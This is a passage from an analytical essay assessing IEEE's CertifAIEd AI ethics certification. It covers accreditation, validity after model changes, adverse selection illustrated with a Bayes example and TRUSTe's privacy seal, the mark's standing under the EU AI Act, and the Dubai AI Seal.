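Accreditation would add some outside control over certifiers. IEEE's public material names no accreditation body that oversees CertifAIEd certification. IEEE SA's *IEEE Conformity Assessment Program (ICAP) FAQs*, which covers its certification work in general, says that IEEE SA will use test laboratories with "established quality systems" and relevant expertise, which leaves IEEE to judge its own partners.

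Accredited AI certification exists elsewhere. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reports that by November 2025 the British certifier BSI had accreditation from both the British and the Dutch authorities to certify against it. Certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) dates to July 2025. Both standards concern an organisation's management system, so neither would show a buyer whether a particular product is fair. BSI's clients also pay it, so accreditation does not remove the conflict of interest, but it adds a body that can punish a certifier for giving in to it.

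### After the mark

A certificate describes a product as it was on the day someone assessed it. Developers retrain AI systems, feed them new data and swap the underlying model for a newer one, sometimes within weeks. So it matters how long the certificate stays valid and how changes to the system affect it.

IEEE's public descriptions of the product certification give no expiry date, but its credentials for people do expire. IEEE SA's *Certificate of Recognition* (2024), issued to an authorised assessor, is valid for two years, which gives IEEE a regular chance to drop a careless assessor if it reviews their work. Products seem to get no such regular check, judging by the prices. A company pays for the "Assessed with" listing every year, apparently without a new assessment, and pays for the upgrade to certification once.

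IEEE also doesn't say which changes to a product would require a new assessment. It lists "continuous improvement" as the last step of certification, meaning that the client should use the findings to refine its product. The published process would not require Wiener Stadtwerke to tell anyone if it replaced its email classifier with a large language model.

The published process also has no way for outsiders to complain about a certified product and no rules for suspending or withdrawing the mark. IEEE owns the mark, and its contracts presumably let it stop a company from using it, but no withdrawal is publicly known. This may be only because few products have the mark and none has gone badly wrong. The registry wouldn't necessarily reveal a withdrawal, since IEEE SA says that in its certification programmes a product is listed "upon agreement with the customer". A missing entry could mean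 that IEEE withdrew the certificate or that the customer never wanted a listing.

By comparison, ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a three-year certification cycle with a surveillance audit at least once a year, a complaints procedure, and rules for suspension and withdrawal. Annual audits can also be superficial, but they give auditors a regular chance to notice that a system has changed.

### "Continually accountable" products for children

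IEEE makes a stronger promise for its newest branch, Responsible AI for Children. In its press release of 14 October 2026, IEEE says the certification helps ensure that children's AI products are "independently tested and continually accountable" for safety. The German version goes further and describes the products as "kontinuierlich überprüft" (continually checked). According to IEEE SA's *Verantwortungsvolle KI für Kinder* (2026), the first certificate went to an education platform from Greece's National Centre for Scientific Research.

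The promise has some basis. In a flyer from August 2026, IEEE sets out an assessment scheme that covers a product's whole life, from the developer's governance and the risks to children through to monitoring, updates, change control and retirement after release. This improves on a scheme that looks only at design, because a developer has to show that it has thought about what happens when the product changes.

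A procedure for updates does not ensure that anyone checks them. The flyer describes no return visit by an assessor, no deadline for renewal and no duty to report changes to IEEE. "Independently tested" is also generous if assessors only review the developer's evidence, as they do in the main programme. Katina Michael, who chairs the working group behind one of the scheme's two underlying standards, describes the certification more carefully in a quotation that IEEE displays. She says it "embeds accountability by design" and protects children "from the outset".

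Suppose a developer earns the certificate for a homework tutor in October and moves the tutor to a new language model in January. The new model might be worse at recognising a child in distress. For the tutor to be continually accountable, someone other than the developer would have to test it again in January, and IEEE would have to take the mark away if it failed.

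## Does the mark single out better AI? Registers, surveys and an older scheme

Lenient assessors and a certificate with no expiry date would matter less if products with the mark were still clearly better than those without it. Even an imperfect test helps buyers if marked products are more likely to be sound than unmarked ones.

Besides ethics-washing, Cihon and colleagues describe "means-ends decoupling" as another way a scheme can fail to single out better AI. The product meets the criteria, but the criteria don't achieve the scheme's purpose. For example, a company could write an excellent ethics policy, earn a 5 for it, and still sell a biased hiring tool, and stricter assessors would not prevent this.

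The best evidence that certification can work comes from ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Studies found that certified companies were more likely to have environmental management practices, and that companies with those practices performed better environmentally. These are correlations, and cleaner companies may have been more willing to apply. That hardly matters to a buyer, because a mark that careful companies seek out is useful even if it changes nobody's behaviour.

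Voluntary certification has a problem if careless companies are keener to get it than careful ones, which economists call adverse selection. IEEE's flyer offers customers an "image of responsibility", and IEEE also invites them to "leverage IEEE's established brand and reputation". A careful company may want that too, but a company with a poor reputation needs it more.

### How a mark can be worthless

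Suppose 1,000 AI products are on the market and 700 of them are sound. Makers apply for a mark for 10% of the sound products, and 95% of those pass. Makers of unsound products are keener, so they apply for 20% of theirs, and half of those pass.

Of the 70 sound products that enter, about 67 pass, as do 30 of the 60 unsound ones. About 97 products therefore carry the mark, and 69% of them are sound. Because 70% of all products are sound, a buyer would do just as well by ignoring the mark, even though the assessors passed nearly every sound product and rejected half of the unsound ones.

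Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives the general condition from Bayes' rule. A mark should raise a buyer's confidence only if sound products are more likely to get it than unsound ones:

P(mark | sound) > P(mark | unsound)

In the example, the left side is 10% × 95% = 9.5%, and the right side is 20% × 50% = 10%. The table shows what happens if the assessors get stricter with unsound products and everything else stays the same.

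| Share of unsound applicants that pass | Share of marked products that are sound |
|---|---|
| 50% | 69% |
| 47.5% | 70% |
| 25% | 82% |
| 10% | 92% |

The mark becomes informative once fewer than 47.5% of unsound applicants pass. It would also become more informative if more makers of sound products applied. If the makers of 20% of the sound products applied instead of 10%, the share of certified products that are sound would rise from 69% to 82% with no change in how strict the assessors are.

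IEEE's heavy paperwork could make the mark either a better or a worse guide to which AI products are sound. Cihon and colleagues warn that an onerous assessment can deter applicants who would have passed. But it might also deter careless companies, which would find it hard to write anything like Vienna's 150-page Case for Ethics. IEEE could help a little by publishing how many companies apply and how many pass. Settling the question would also require an independent way to tell which products are sound, which is rare, though Edelman had one for websites.

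### TRUSTe's privacy seal

TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites displayed on their registration and checkout pages. According to Edelman, a group of trustworthy companies founded TRUSTe because they preferred private certification to the regulation the US government was threatening.

Edelman used data from the company SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each web form a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed any programs it found, using a separate virtual computer for each, and scanned them for spyware. Edelman reports in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that, among more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

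Most sites with the seal were therefore fine, but a user who relied on it would have doubled the risk. The difference remained when Edelman compared only "complex" commercial sites, so the seal being common among sites with more to go wrong doesn't fully explain it. Sites with BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did slightly better than sites with no seal. Adverse selection is therefore a risk for voluntary schemes, but not inevitable.

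Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. A more serious problem is that SiteAdvisor didn't measure what TRUSTe certified. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. TRUSTe (2006) made a similar objection in its reply to an early version of the study, saying that SiteAdvisor was not "an authority on privacy". This is a good defence against the charge that TRUSTe ignored its own criteria, but it does little to defend the seal, because users who saw the seal probably expected not to get spyware.

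TRUSTe also said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every certified site had to change something first. The failure rate is weak evidence, because the invented scheme above rejects about 26% of applicants and its mark is still worthless. The changes are a better argument for the mark, because an assessment that improves products also improves the pool of marked ones. If the assessors in the example had got makers to repair ten of the 30 unsound products that passed, 79% of marked products would be sound. But the sites Edelman measured had already made the changes TRUSTe required, and they still did worse than uncertified sites.

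TRUSTe rarely punished its members. Edelman cites a count of two revoked certifications in ten years. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and by its own account none of them required a member to change anything. TRUSTe pointed to its public expulsion of one company, Gratis Internet, as proof that it enforced its rules. In a comment under the reply, Carolyn Hodge wrote on TRUSTe's behalf that some companies had left the programme because Edelman had pointed them out. This suggests that TRUSTe acted on evidence but depended on outsiders to find it.

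TRUSTe had told the public that it recertified its members every year. In November 2014, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. A final order in March 2015 barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process and required it to pay $200,000 (FTC, 2015). MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* reports that consumer groups called the payment "far too low to deter future violations". The FTC replied that the payment was a significant portion of what clients had paid TRUSTe for the missing reviews.

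The FTC had a case because TRUSTe had made a specific promise. IEEE has been vaguer about CertifAIEd. Its *From Compliance to Competitive Advantage* lists "regular recertification" among best practices for certified organisations but gives no interval, so it sets no deadline.

TRUSTe's record doesn't show that CertifAIEd suffers from adverse selection. IEEE asks for far more evidence than TRUSTe seems to have asked for, and the first organisation to earn its mark was a public utility with a harmless email sorter. But Edelman also offers a theory of how a scheme can start well and decline. Its first members are trustworthy and give the seal a good name. Users are slow to notice when worse companies join, so those companies profit from the seal in the meantime. If that is right, a respectable first customer is weak evidence of who will apply once the mark is well known.

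### Trust and whether it is deserved

People respond to seals. Edelman cites research on price-comparison sites in which merchants with a seal could charge more without losing customers. TRUSTe advertised that one client's registrations had gone up. So a seal can be good for business even when certified sites are worse than uncertified ones.

The same caution applies to surveys about AI labels. If people say they would trust a labelled system more, the survey measures only their trust, since they would give the same answer if the label were undeserved. A more useful experiment would ask participants to choose between AI products that researchers had already tested, some sound and some not, and check whether the label helped them choose the sound ones.

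IEEE treats trust mainly as something for a company to win. *How Small Businesses Can Build Trust Through AI Ethics Certification*, published by IEEE, cites surveys in which most consumers do not trust AI with their data, and presents this distrust as an opportunity for certified firms to stand out. Some of that distrust is presumably justified, and a label that removed it without improving the product would leave consumers worse off.

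Evidence about the products would help IEEE's case. IEEE claims that certified organisations have fewer AI-related incidents but gives no figures, source or comparison group. The article describes several well-known failures, including Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which began posting offensive messages within a day, but doesn't compare any of them with a certified system. Its only example of such a system is Vienna's.

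### Three hundred assessors and two confirmed products

IEEE may have too few certified products for such a comparison. IEEE SA reported 167 authorised assessors in November 2024, and IEEE's published list had about 305 names by July 2026.

IEEE has a product registry but gives no total on its main product page. Two certifications under the main programme are confirmed. IEEE announced Vienna's in 2021 and issued Digicust a certificate for its customs software. This count excludes the Greek education platform that IEEE certified in 2026 under the separate children's branch, and products with the lesser "Assessed with" logo, which IEEE lists separately.

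There may well be other certified products, but even if there were 30, IEEE would have about ten assessors for each product it had ever certified. People probably take the training because an assessor credential looks good on a consultant's CV, whether or not any client asks for an assessment.

The small number of certificates doesn't make the existing ones wrong, but it makes the mark little help in comparing products, and a buyer can learn almost nothing from its absence. In the example above, even if only 10% of unsound applicants passed, 68% of the unmarked products would be sound, almost the same as in the whole market. A buyer who avoided unmarked products would be rejecting hundreds of sound ones.

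### Certifying the company instead of the product

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, is the obvious alternative for a company that wants a certificate, and its network of accredited certifiers is growing. By September 2026, the joint accreditation authority of Australia and New Zealand had approved four bodies to certify against it (Lagonsin, 2026, *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*).

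A certificate for the company doesn't cover a particular product, so it doesn't go out of date every time a developer retrains a model. For this reason, Cihon and colleagues recommend that AI certification emphasise governance criteria of lasting value. The ISO 14001 studies are also more relevant to company certificates, because that standard covers management systems too.

In principle, CertifAIEd certifies a particular product rather than an organisation. Digicust's certificate, for example, names version 06.2024 of a product called DEXTER IDP. In practice the two kinds of certification overlap, since much of Vienna's evidence concerned the organisation and not the classifier. A buyer who cares about a specific product would need its test results, which CertifAIEd doesn't publish.

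### What the mark counts for in law

IEEE says on its main product page that the programme demonstrates "compliance with regulatory mandates". For the EU's AI Act, this is misleading, because the mark doesn't bring the presumption of compliance that harmonised standards do. The European Commission explains that this presumption leaves authorities to prove that the product does not comply.

The harmonised standards were late. In May 2026, the European Commission still expected the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to publish the first ones that year. The Commission must then check each standard against the Act before it can be cited in the Official Journal. The planned standards cover ten areas, including risk management, dataset quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

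The Commission says that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 are not aligned with the quality management system that the Act requires, and it has asked for a new standard. So a company with both CertifAIEd and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates still has to show separately that a high-risk system complies.

IEEE's articles are not a safe guide to the Act. One gives the maximum fine as 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue and another as 7%. IEEE says in its flyer that certification can "reduce liability", and a thorough Case for Ethics may help a company show a court that it took care. But IEEE states on Digicust's certificate that it gives no warranty and "assumes no liability of any kind", so a customer harmed by a certified product shouldn't count on compensation from IEEE.

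### Preparing for regulation and winning contracts

A better argument for certification than legal compliance is that it gets companies to do useful work early. IEEE argues this for small businesses in particular, because fixing a finished system costs more than designing it well. Much of the material they would collect for a Case for Ethics would also be useful under the AI Act, as the Joint Research Centre's reviewers suggested.

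This is a good reason to go through the assessment, but it doesn't make the mark informative. A company could get most of the benefit by working through the criteria without applying for the mark. Outsiders gain from the mark only if it separates firms that did the work from firms that only produced the paperwork.

Buyers could also make the mark matter by demanding it. IEEE advises businesses to ask AI vendors whether they can demonstrate compliance with "standards like IEEE CertifAIEd", and says certified companies can respond faster to requests for proposals that ask for proof of ethics. It doesn't name a buyer that has made such a request. Cihon and colleagues agree that voluntary schemes can succeed where customers want them, and add that governments can help through liability rules or tax credits.

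The Dubai AI Seal, which Dubai's government launched in January 2025, shows how strongly demand can affect uptake. Companies must hold the seal to partner with the government, and applying is free, according to CXO Insight Middle East. BABL AI's *Dubai Launches 'Dubai AI Seal' to Promote Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that more than 325 companies had applied by mid-May. IEEE has more than 20 authorised assessors in Dubai, but a local company that wants government work has a much stronger reason to get the city's seal.

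The Dubai seal, however, is a weak test of ethics. The government assesses a company's AI services, staff expertise and projects. The highest tier goes to the companies that contribute most to Dubai's economy and technology, according to Middle East AI News' *Global firms e& and IBM receive Dubai AI Seal certification*. A powerful buyer can make a seal popular even when it is a poor guide to a company's ethics.

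If a powerful buyer required CertifAIEd, adverse selection would largely disappear, because careful companies would have to apply along with careless ones. With the pass rates from the example and every company applying, 82% of marked products would be sound, up from 69%. That assumes assessors stayed as strict as before, but companies with poor products would now need the mark to stay in business and would look hard for an assessor willing to grant it.
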